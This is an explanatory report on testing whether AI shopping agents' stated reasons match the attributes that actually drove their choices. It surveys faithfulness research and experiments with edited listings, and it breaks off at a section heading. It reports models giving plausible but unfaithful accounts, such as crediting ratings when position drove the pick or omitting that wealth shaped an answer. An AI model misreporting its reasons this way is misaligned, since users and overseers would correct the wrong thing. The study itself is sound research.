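# Do AI agents' stated reasons match what drove their choices when instructions are vague?

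## What is being asked when an agent explains a choice the user left open?

A web agent is a language model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. It searches, clicks, fills in forms and, if the user allows it, pays. Researchers want to know what drives these agents' choices and whether the agents' explanations for them are true. It is hardest to tell whether an explanation is true when the user has said little about what they want.

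Suppose a user tells an agent only to "buy a good pair of headphones." The agent finds two pairs. The first costs $79, has 4.6 stars and a "best seller" badge, and appears at the top of the results. The second costs $72, has 4.4 stars and appears just below. The agent buys the first pair and writes that it chose it for its higher rating.

That may well be true. But the first pair was also at the top of the page and had the badge, and either could have decided the choice. One way to test this is to run the same errand many times with the two ratings swapped. If the agent keeps buying the top pair, which now has the lower rating, then the rating did not decide the choice.

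A listing is one option as the agent sees it, with its title, price, rating, reviews, badges and place on the page. An attribute is any feature of a listing that an experimenter can edit, including its position. A driver is an attribute whose change alters the probability that the agent picks the listing. The stated reason is the agent's account of what determined its pick. It can be wrong by leaving out an attribute that affected the choice (an unnamed driver) or by crediting one that did not (a named non-driver). If position alone determined the pick in the headphones case, the agent made both mistakes.

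*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts that most web agents share: a language model that interprets the instruction and the page, a memory or scratchpad, and tools for clicking, typing and scrolling. The agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and revises the plan until the task is finished. Some agents read the page as HTML, the structured text that a browser turns into the visible page, and others look at screenshots. A badge may therefore reach the model as two words in a long document or as a gold star in a picture. In both cases the model receives it along with the price and the rating, and nothing on the page indicates which of them are proper reasons for buying and which are decoration.

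An instruction is vague when it names a goal but not the criteria for choosing. A user who asks for "good" headphones, for example, hasn't said how many dollars an extra tenth of a star in the ratings is worth, or whether comfort matters more than sound. According to Gebreegziabher and colleagues, the agent fills this gap with preferences it picked up in training or inferred from earlier interactions with the user. They conclude that web agents "are not neutral optimizers".

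A user who asks for a good pair of headphones can't check the purchase against the request, as they could if they had asked for the cheapest over-ear pair with at least 4.5 stars. They probably never saw the other listings, and they won't repeat the purchase many times with the ratings swapped to see whether the choice changes. They have only the agent's statement about the rating, which also tells them what the agent took "good" to mean. They will rely on that statement when deciding whether to trust the agent next time or add a criterion, so if it is wrong, they will correct the wrong thing.

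### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual definitions of faithful and plausible explanations come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about explaining the output of language-processing models. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects the reasoning behind the model's decision, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. The paper's example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case, because the judge will act on it.

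Experimenters can't directly observe the "true reasoning process" behind a shopping agent's choice of headphones, but they can measure what drives its choices by editing listings and seeing how the choices change. For a shopping agent, then, an explanation is faithful to the extent that the stated reason matches those drivers. This notion is narrower than the one Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind, since an agent could name all the right attributes and still misdescribe how it weighed them, but experimenters can test it.

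Asking people whether an agent's reason sounds right does not test whether that reason drove the choice. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that humans cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. "I chose the higher rating" sounds sensible even if the agent picked the top listing without comparing ratings. Jacovi and Goldberg reject answer keys written by humans for the same reason, since a key records what the model should have relied on rather than what it did rely on.

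They also argue that an explanation can help people without being faithful. For example, a system that is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to a model could instead highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation was highlighted, and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every highlight was false.

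Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation is shorter than the process it describes and leaves out information, so a critic can always find an input where the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg think collecting such counterexamples is unproductive. They would rather ask for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use. For shopping agents, that means asking how often the stated reason is right, and about which attributes.

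Whether the agent chose well is also a separate question. Suppose the $79 headphones really are the better pair. An agent that bought them because they came first, but credited the rating, made a good purchase and gave a plausible but unfaithful reason. If an agent bought a bad pair because of its best-seller badge and said so, its reason would be faithful. Most users would find that reason weak, but it would be far more useful to them than the unfaithful one.

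### Stockings and faces

Psychologists encountered this problem in people long before shopping agents existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described two studies they ran in shops under the guise of a consumer survey. In one, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, said which pair was of the best quality, and explained their choice.

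People strongly favoured the right-most pair of stockings, choosing it over the left-most by almost four to one according to Nisbett and Wilson. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the shares from a 1978 follow-up paper: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right. With 52 people, that is about 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices, so the ratio between the two ends was nearer three and a half to one. No one mentioned position when explaining the choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly. They cited attributes such as the quality of the stockings instead. The second study found the same preference for the right among 378 people who compared four nightgowns, although the nightgowns, unlike the stockings, did differ.

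The paper also documents the opposite mistake, which people discuss less. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Readers who had not seen the description predicted much the same effect.

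From results like these, Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by consulting a theory of what usually causes such choices, without observing the process itself. On this account, people get the answer right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is something like an item's position on a table. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports.

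Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, soon objected to the paper's statistical tests, its definition of causality, and its thesis, which in their view no evidence could refute. They also made the criticism of the stocking study that has lasted, which Newell and Shanks (2014) set out in full in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. People looked at the stockings one at a time, from left to right. Suppose each person preferred the current pair whenever it was at least as good as the previous one. With identical stockings, this rule always leads to the right-most pair. Someone following it could truthfully cite quality and deny that position mattered, because they were comparing quality and position affected the choice only by fixing the order of the comparisons. If position counts as an unconscious influence here, Newell and Shanks write, then so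 does the day of the week when someone views four apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. To show that people were wrong about themselves, the interviewers would have had to ask about the one-by-one comparison, and they never did. *Telling Just What We Know (2025)* makes a related complaint, that sceptics have confused what causes a decision process with the process itself.

I do not need to be in the shopper's head, so to speak, to see why this matters for agents.

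The headphones agent may read the results from the top and stop at the first pair that seems good enough. The explanation "They had a good rating" would then be true but would leave out the pair's position in the results, which also drove the choice. This omission matters to the user because sellers can pay for a place at the top.

A commentary printed alongside Newell and Shanks argues that identical stockings give shoppers no good reason to prefer one pair, so any reason they offer is bound to be wrong. It compares the task to testing colour vision in the dark, since failing it is little evidence of how well people know their reasons when they have some. An agent given a vague instruction and a page of near-identical listings is in much the same position, but one choosing between two pairs of headphones with different prices and ratings has real differences to go on.

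The well-known position effect also varies between studies. Nakajima and colleagues found that Japanese diners taking chopsticks, and also supermarket shoppers, tended to choose items on the right, but they cite an American supermarket study in which shoppers favoured the middle.

When people have reasons, they can be good at reporting them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation for each participant was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Outside observers who had seen all the choices did worse, which suggests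 that the participants were not just guessing from their own behaviour. But the attributes were things people would happily cite, such as the size of a home or the plot of a film, so the result leaves open how accurately people would report an influence they would be embarrassed to name.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure. They gave reasons for the rejected face with as much confidence and detail as for the faces they had chosen, and some cited features that only the rejected face had.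 The researchers named the effect choice blindness. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

### When the agent gives its reason

The shoppers and the participants with the photographs gave their reasons after choosing. An agent can also give its reason at other times, and the timing affects what we can learn from the reason.

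Before an agent chooses, a user can ask which features it will go by. The agent has not bought anything yet, so its answer is a forecast and cannot be a rationalisation of a purchase. An experimenter can check that forecast against the picks that follow. But the answer stays in the text that the model reads when it chooses, so it may influence the choice. An agent that says it will go by ratings may do so because it said it would. That could be good for the user, but an experimenter learns little about what the agent would have done if nobody had asked.

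Many models also produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action, and web agents may keep memory notes as they move between pages. This text can show which listings the agent compared and where it dropped one. It can also affect the choice, because the model reads it before clicking. If the agent has moved on to a third page and kept only the note "4.6 stars, $79", the badge on the first page can no longer affect the choice directly, though it may have been why the agent took the note. If the whole page is still in view, the badge can influence the model whether or not the reasoning text mentions it.

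Finally, the user can ask afterwards, when the agent answers from a record that already contains its pick. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows how that pick can affect the answer. The researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Every run had the same transcript and therefore the same model state at that point, so there was no secret choice to find. Once the model had named an option, its later preference matched that option in about 99% of the continuations, and its explanations followed it too. In a control, the researchers put a secret choice and a reason for it into the text beforehand, and the model repeated that reason.

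So an agent can later recover a reason it wrote down when it made the choice. If the headphones agent wrote "top result, best seller, fine" before it clicked, it may repeat that reason when asked afterwards. If it wrote nothing, it has only the listings and the purchase to go on, and a stranger shown both would probably say it chose the headphones for their higher rating.

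## How does the test work, from edited listing to score?

An experimenter gives an agent a vague errand and records what it picks and the reason it gives. The experimenter then edits one attribute of the listings, keeps everything else the same, and repeats the errand many times. Researchers call this a counterfactual edit because it shows what the agent would have done if the page had been different. If the edit changes a listing's choice share (the fraction of runs in which the agent picks it), the attribute is a driver. The experimenter then checks whether the agent's stated reasons name that attribute.

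### The errand and the page

The instruction has to stay the same in every run, since a change in wording could change the pick. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) told agents to find a "good" product, such as a stapler or a fitness watch, for someone who had given no requirements, and to use their judgment about what would suit a typical person. In each run, the agents also had to explain before buying which criteria they had put first, how each product did on them, and why their pick was better.

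In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had their agents write out their thinking and a short memory note before each action. In both studies the agent writes before it picks, so the writing can affect the pick, but the comparison between pages is still valid as long as the request is identical in every run.

The page also must not change on its own. Real shops change their prices and reorder their results all the time, so Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop that shows eight listings in two rows of four. The agent chooses from a screenshot of this grid. Cherep and colleagues instead wrote software that rewrites each page of a shopping site before the agent reads it. Their agent gets two product pages in separate browser tabs and has to put one of the products in the cart.

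### What each edit isolates

Swapping the ratings of the $79 and $72 headphones leaves their names, prices, badges and positions unchanged, so any change in how often the agent chooses each pair comes from the ratings. The swap shifts the difference in ratings by 0.4 stars, because the $79 pair goes from 0.2 stars ahead to 0.2 stars behind.

Swapping positions leaves each listing's contents unchanged. An agent that chooses only by contents will buy the same listing wherever it appears, while one that chooses only by position will keep buying whatever is on top. Eight listings have too many possible orders to try them all, so Allouah and colleagues shuffled the listings at random. On the same pages they also randomly varied the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges, producing 500 versions for each kind of product. They then separated the effects with a conditional logit, a statistical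 model of choices among several options. Many attributes can change at once if the changes are random, because over hundreds of pages a high rating appears in the top row about as often as in the bottom one.

Equalising an attribute means giving both products the same value, say 4.5 stars. This mostly shows how the other attributes affect the choice, since the rating can't decide it. Cherep and colleagues first selected pairs of products with identical ratings and then, in a further experiment, edited the prices within each pair to match as well. Equal ratings also make the stated reason unusually easy to check. If both products have 4.5 stars and the agent says it chose the one with the higher rating, the experimenter can tell without a rerun that the agent has misdescribed the page.

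Cherep and colleagues tested badges, which were lines of text under the product title, such as "This product is a best seller!" They showed each pair of products in three versions: without a badge, with one on the first product, and with one on the second. The third version tests whether a badge can get the agent to choose the second product instead of the one it sees first. Ten badges and fifty pairs of products made 1,500 versions in all. Adding a version with a neutral line of text would also show whether the praise matters or any extra line has the same effect.

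Some edits are less clean than these, since a much lower price, for example, may also suggest a worse product.

### Why one rerun is not enough

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pick different headphones from the same page. Suppose an agent picks pair A 70% of the time and pair B 30% of the time, and an edit doesn't change these rates. If an experimenter runs the errand once before the edit and once after it, the chance of seeing A and then B is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, and the chance of seeing B and then A is the same. So in 42% of such tests, the agent's choice would change even though the edit had no effect.

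A single rerun can also hide a real effect. Suppose a different edit raises A's share from 70% to 90%, a fairly large effect. The picks before and after the edit differ with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 34%, so this edit produces fewer switches than the edit that has no effect. Telling the two edits apart requires comparing choice shares over many runs instead of counting switches between single runs.

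The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If A's share is really 90% on one page and 80% on another, 100 runs on each page will measure the difference to within about 10 points either way, so the experimenter couldn't be confident that there was any difference. With 400 runs on each page, the margin shrinks to about 5 points.

Experimenters can also turn down the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Cherep and colleagues set it to 0.1 where they could. At a low temperature, an agent tends to make the same choice each time it sees the same page, so an edit will often either leave that choice unchanged or reverse it completely. Experimenters need many different pages to measure how common reversals are, which is one reason to use fifty pairs of products instead of one.

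### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an experimenter sends an agent to buy a good pair of headphones from a page with two listings, A and B. Across runs, the experimenter varies which listing comes first and which has the higher rating. The numbers below are the share of runs in which the agent chooses A for each of the four combinations.

| | A has the higher rating | A has the lower rating |
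|---|---|---|
| A comes first | 90% | 80% |
| A comes second | 35% | 25% |

A drops 55 points when it moves from first to second place, whether it has the higher rating (from 90% to 35%) or the lower one (from 80% to 25%), so the position effect is 55 points. A drops 10 points when it gets the lower rating, in either place, so the rating effect is 10 points.

The average of the four shares is 57.5%. Over the whole experiment, A and B come first equally often and have the higher rating equally often, so neither position nor rating can explain why A does better than 50%. Something else about A must help it, perhaps its brand or its best-seller badge. The experimenter could test the badge next.

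The effects don't always add up this way. If the shares had been 90% and 60% when A came first, but 35% for both ratings when it came second, the rating would have changed the share by 30 points in the first position and not at all in the second. Reporting only the average rating effect of 15 points would hide that difference.

Now suppose that the agent cites the rating in 95% of its reasons and never mentions position. Position is then a very large unnamed driver. The agent is right to mention the rating, which does affect its choices, but it presents a weak driver as the main one. A user who reads "I chose A for its higher rating" would expect the agent to buy B if the ratings were reversed. But with A at the top of the page, the agent would still buy A four times out of five.

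### Coding the reasons

The 95% figure comes from coding, a step in which a person or program reads every reason and records which attributes it names. The hard part is deciding what counts as naming an attribute.

Suppose the agent writes, "The first result is a wireless pair with 4.6 stars, and its high rating makes it the best choice." The agent mentions position only to identify the listing and gives the rating as its reason. A coder who searched for the word "first" would wrongly conclude that the agent had acknowledged the effect of position. Agents that write long reviews of every product cause this error more often, because they mention nearly every attribute on the page. It helps to record separately whether the agent mentions an attribute and whether it says that attribute decided its choice.

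People can do this coding, but an experiment may produce tens of thousands of reasons, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that classifies text. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) gave their judge the question, the answer, the explanation and a list of attributes, and had it decide whether the explanation implied that each attribute influenced the answer. For one experiment, they told it not to count anything the explanation "merely mentions". An explanation could, for example, mention a job candidate's gender while implying that it made no difference. The researchers checked 20 of the judge's outputs from that experiment by hand and found them all correct. That's encouraging, but the sample was small and the case was easy, with only three attributes.

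A better check has two people code the same sample independently, then compares their codes with each other and with the judge's. Raw percentage agreement can be misleading, because two coders who each label 95% of reasons "names the rating" at random will still agree about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If two coders each used that label for 95% of reasons and agreed on 95% of them, their kappa would be only about 0.47.

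### Turning the comparison into a score

The experimenter now has a list of each attribute's effect on the choice and how often the agent names it in its reasons. One way to compare effects with reasons is to compute two shares. The share of unnamed drivers is the fraction of drivers that the agent leaves out of its reasons. In the invented example, the drivers are position and rating, and the agent leaves out position, so this share is 50%. The share of named non-drivers is the fraction of named attributes that don't affect the choice. The agent names only rating, which does affect the choice, so this share is 0%.

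Both scores depend on how large an effect must be for an attribute to count as a driver. Suppose the experimenter ignores effects smaller than 15 points. The rating, at 10 points, no longer counts, so position is the only driver left. The agent never names position in its reasons, so the share of unnamed drivers becomes 100%. It names only the rating, so the share of named non-drivers also becomes 100%. The agent's scores have gone from mediocre to the worst possible, although its behavior hasn't changed. A study that reports these scores should therefore also report the cut-off and the effects.

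The shares also need to appear together. An agent that always said it considered price, rating, reviews, badges and position would never leave out a driver, but its explanations would be useless to a user. Only the share of named non-drivers would show this.

Rank agreement avoids the cut-off. The experimenter ranks the attributes by the size of their effects, ranks them again by how often the reasons name them, and measures how well the two rankings match. In the invented example the rankings are reversed, as they should be when the reasons present a weak driver as the main one. But two attributes can only be in the same order or the opposite one, so rank agreement is not very informative unless the experimenter has tested several more. None of the scores can detect a driver that the experimenter didn't edit.

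### Earlier tests that inserted a word

Researchers first developed formal versions of this comparison for models that answer questions about short texts. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted a word or short phrase into the text and checked whether the model's answer changed. If the answer changed but the new explanation contained none of the inserted words, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

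In one example, a model reads a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument, then the statement "A tall person in a suit." It has to decide whether the description supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The model first answers "neither" and explains that not all men are tall. After the researchers change the statement to "a tall person in a blue suit", it correctly answers "contradiction", but it explains that "a man is not a tall person" and doesn't mention blue.

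To find words that changed the answer, the researchers trained a second model to suggest insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. They tested four versions of T5-base, a small language model, on three sets of questions. In the worst case for each set, they found an unfaithful explanation for 37%, 52% and 59% of the examples. The researchers warn that these figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general. They were searching for failures, and trying more words on each example could only raise the percentages.

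They searched the explanations for exact matches to the inserted words, then checked 800 explanations by hand and found no missed paraphrases. I expect exact matching to do much worse on shopping agents, which can refer to a rating as "well reviewed", "loved by customers" or "4.6 stars".

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still used the test, with 20 insertions for each example, all written by a GPT model. But as with the agent that lists everything, a model that repeated the whole input as its explanation would never fail, because it would always include the inserted word.

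*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a remedy called the correlational counterfactual test. It uses all the insertions, including those that made little difference, to measure whether explanations mention a word more often when it had a larger effect. A model that mentions everything gets no credit, because its mentions don't distinguish the words that mattered from those that didn't. The test measures a word's effect by how much the model's probabilities for each answer shift, rather than by whether the answer changed. For a choice between two pairs of headphones, that shift is the change in choice share, so moving A from 90% to 35% counts as 0.55. In tests on Llama-2 models, explanations mentioned influential words more often than others, and the link was stronger in larger models.

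However, many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. So in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) went back to recording only whether the answer changed, but kept the correlation. Across their experiments, this simpler score accounted for 92% of the variation in the 2024 score. The 2023 score accounted for only 9%, so the choice of test greatly affects which models look faithful.

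They also showed that a correlation depends on how many of the edits matter. Suppose an agent names 80% of the attributes that affected its choice and 20% of those that didn't. By their formula, its score is 0.60 if half of the edits matter but 0.41 if only one in ten does, even though its explanations are equally good in both cases. An experimenter could therefore make an agent look less faithful by testing many attributes that nobody expected to matter. To avoid this problem, Siegel and colleagues proposed another score, which uses explanations of different lengths and measures how well the mentions separate influential words from the rest.

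### The closest formal measure: *Walk the Talk?*

Inserting an adjective is very different from changing a product's rating or its position on a page. Matton and colleagues came closer to the headphones test by editing whole concepts, such as a person's age or a patient's symptoms, and sampling many answers to each version of a question.

Their opening example could be adapted into a shopping test with few changes. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a question that leaves the criteria open. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman, and each had a couple of good qualities. In 100 runs, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. The model chose candidate A, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited the candidates' skills and ages, but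 never their gender.

The formal measure assigns two numbers to each concept in a question. The causal concept effect measures how much the model's answers change when the concept changes:

CE = the average, over all edits to the concept, of KL(answers to the edited question ‖ answers to the original question)

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how surprising the new answers would be, on average, to someone who expected the old ones. It is zero if nothing has changed. In the invented example, A is first and higher rated on the original page, with shares of 90% for A and 10% for B. Moving A to second place changes these to 35% and 65%, which gives a CE of 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.9) + 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.1), or about 0.89. Swapping the ratings gives a CE of about 0.04. The position effect is five and a half times the rating effect in percentage points but about twenty times as large by this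 measure, because the divergence grows faster than the change in shares.

The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the probability that the model's explanation implies that the concept influenced its answer. In the invented example, it is 0.95 for the rating and 0 for position. The full definition averages over explanations for both the original and edited questions, but Matton and colleagues used only those for the original questions, partly to save money.

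A model's faithfulness on one question is the Pearson correlation between the CE and EE values of all the question's concepts. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly, and negative if the model tends to cite the concepts that matter less. The headphones agent would get −1 if position and rating were the only concepts compared. Faithfulness on a dataset is the average over its questions.

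GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, sorted them into broad categories and wrote the edited questions, either removing a concept or replacing its value. The researchers collected 50 answers to every version. These give only a rough estimate of each effect, so they fitted a statistical model to the whole dataset at once. They assumed that concepts in the same category, such as race and gender, tend to have effects of similar size, though possibly in opposite directions. This lets estimates for questions with little data also use data from other questions. They used a second model of the same kind to estimate the correlations, because a typical question in one of the datasets had only four or five concepts.

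One dataset had 30 questions designed to bring out social biases, and the other had 30 medical exam questions about patients. The researchers needed 14,900 answers from each model for the first dataset and 17,200 for the second. The table gives the faithfulness scores with 90% credible intervals, which are ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true value, according to the researchers' statistical model.

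| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The individual questions are more informative than the averages. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. One asks for help with measurements while the other checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell, and its explanations always discussed what the men were doing. But what they were doing had almost no effect on its answers (a CE of 0.03). Their wealth had a large effect (0.64), and the explanations never mentioned it. When the researchers removed the wealth information, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. It seems to have declined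 to choose partly because the question mentioned the men's wealth, but its explanations mentioned only the question's ambiguity.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the opposite mistake on a question about which of two people was trying to buy drugs. About half of its explanations cited the people's race and gender, often as grounds for refusing to guess. But it refused just as often when the question didn't mention race or gender, so as far as this edit could show, those details didn't drive its choice.

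On a medical question about a patient with an eating disorder, removing the statement that she was "alert and oriented" changed Claude's preferred treatment from cognitive-behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. Yet none of its explanations of the original question cited her mental state, while all of them cited her vital signs, which had a much smaller effect on its choice. The change might be sensible, but a doctor reading the explanations would have been wrong about which facts the recommendation depended on.

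The method can also find faithful explanations. Five of the social bias questions had a clear answer in the text, such as who stayed in the car when one person got out and the other "stayed in the driver's seat". All three models scored 0.95 on these.

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models in the table, scored highest of them on both datasets, and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored higher still on the social bias questions, at 0.81. But the intervals overlap heavily, so these scores are weak evidence that explanations get worse as models improve. Siegel and colleagues found the opposite when they tested 75 models with inserted words, with larger and more capable models being more faithful on every score they used. The bias questions may also be especially hard for models with more safety training, because that training makes them more likely to avoid an answer when a question mentions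 someone's identity. I wouldn't draw any conclusion from this about current shopping agents, which run on much newer models than either study tested.

The edits themselves also contain errors. Matton and colleagues checked 50 edited questions from each dataset by hand and found problems in 6% of the social bias sample and 10% of the medical one, such as an edit that changed a concept in one sentence but not in another. A page editor that only swaps two numbers should make fewer errors.

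A more serious problem for shopping tests is that a correlation ignores the absolute size of the effects. One question asked whether a wheelchair user or a jogger was more productive. The edits made little difference to GPT-4o's answers, with CE values of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03 for the three concepts. Its explanations always cited what the two people were doing, which had one of the two larger values, and they received a faithfulness score of 0.80. A shopping agent that bought the same headphones however the page was edited could likewise get a high score by citing an attribute that barely mattered. Readers could see this from the individual effects, which is another reason to publish them alongside the score.

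Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness scores don't suit the most capable models. They propose testing whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs, and they found that explanations consistently helped, though imperfectly. In the headphones case, an observer would read that the agent chose A for its higher rating. If the ratings were then swapped and A stayed at the top of the page, the observer would predict B and be wrong 80% of the time.

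## Which attributes drive the pick when the user gives no criteria?

To check a stated reason, an experimenter needs to know what drives agents' choices. For shopping agents, most of that evidence comes from two large experiments. One used ACES, Allouah and colleagues' mock shop with eight listings, and the other used ABxLab, Cherep and colleagues' software for rewriting product pages. In both, agents respond to ratings and prices, as most users would hope, but also to badges and listing order. How much each attribute matters depends heavily on the model.

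### When one listing is plainly better

Some pages have a right answer even when the user gives no criteria. Allouah and colleagues filled their shop with eight copies of the same product and lowered the price of one. The copies otherwise differed only in their position on the page, so nothing in the listing can justify buying a more expensive one.

In two further versions, all eight copies had random prices, which typically differed from the average by about 30 cents in one version and about 20% in the other. The table shows how often each model failed to buy the cheapest copy. An agent that picked at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

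| Model | One copy 1% cheaper | One copy 5% cheaper | One copy 10% cheaper | Random prices, close together | Random prices, far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 17.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
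| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Newer models usually do better. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed a 10% discount in about a third of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 never missed it. But Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 still failed fairly often when all eight prices differed slightly. This version may have been harder because the agent had to compare all eight prices, whereas a single discount stands out among seven identical ones. Few users would mind losing 30 cents, but they might mind more if the agent wrote that it had bought the cheapest option.

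The same models did well when the user named a criterion that only one product met. None bought the wrong brand, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 went over budget, in 4% of its runs. The Claude models had slightly more trouble with colour, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to buy the pink product 3.8% of the time.

### Putting a weight on each attribute

Real listings usually differ in more than one respect. When one stapler is cheaper and another has better reviews, neither pick is wrong, so an experimenter has to measure how much each attribute affects the choice. Allouah and colleagues did this with eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, using eight real Amazon products of each kind. They varied the positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added three tags at random: "Sponsored", which marks an advertisement, "Overall Pick", which is the shop's endorsement, and a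 tag suggesting that the product is scarce.

Their conditional logit, a kind of model that the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in 1974, gives each listing a score:

V = row + column + tags + b₁ × ln(price) + b₂ × rating + b₃ × ln(number of reviews) + product

The last term is a constant for each product. It absorbs whatever else makes an agent favour that product on every page, such as its brand or its picture. Prices and reviews enter as logarithms so that a 10% price rise counts the same for a stapler as for a washing machine. The scores then give the choice shares:

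share of listing j = exp(Vⱼ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V₈)]

An edit that raises a listing's score by d multiplies its odds of being picked by eᵈ. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rating has a coefficient of 4.913, so an extra tenth of a star adds 0.4913 to the score and multiplies the odds by 1.63. For a listing with a 10% share, this raises the odds from 1 to 9, or 0.111, to 0.182, which is a share of 15.4%.

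For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a listing from the bottom row to the top row adds 1.224 to its score, which multiplies its odds of being picked by 3.4 and raises a 10% chance to about 27%. An extra star in the rating adds 4.913, so the move has about the same effect as a quarter of a star. That is a large effect, because most well-known products on a shopping site have ratings within half a star of each other.

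The next table gives the formula's results for all three models that Allouah and colleagues studied this way. Each entry is the new share of a listing that starts at 10%.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
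| Bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" tag added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models prefer products that are cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed, but they otherwise have little in common. GPT-4.1 is the most sensitive to ratings. The shop's endorsement affects Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices far more than the row a product appears in. The scarcity tag had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini slightly less likely to pick a product.

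The models also favor different columns. If position didn't matter, each of eight equally good listings would be picked 12.5% of the time. The coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the one in the top left corner 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick that one only 11% of the time, the one to its right 27% of the time, and the one in the bottom right corner less than 5% of the time. Gemini favors the two right-hand columns. A seller therefore can't pay for one spot that works best with every model.

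In a real shop, sponsored listings sell well partly because advertisers buy good positions on the page. In ACES, the sponsored tag appears at random, which separates its effect from that of position, and the tag makes a listing less likely to be picked. But with Claude Sonnet 4, a listing picked 10% of the time would be picked about 25% of the time if it moved to the top row and gained the tag. An agent could therefore truthfully say that it discounts advertising and still buy a product because the advertiser paid for its position.

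### Three models, one purchase

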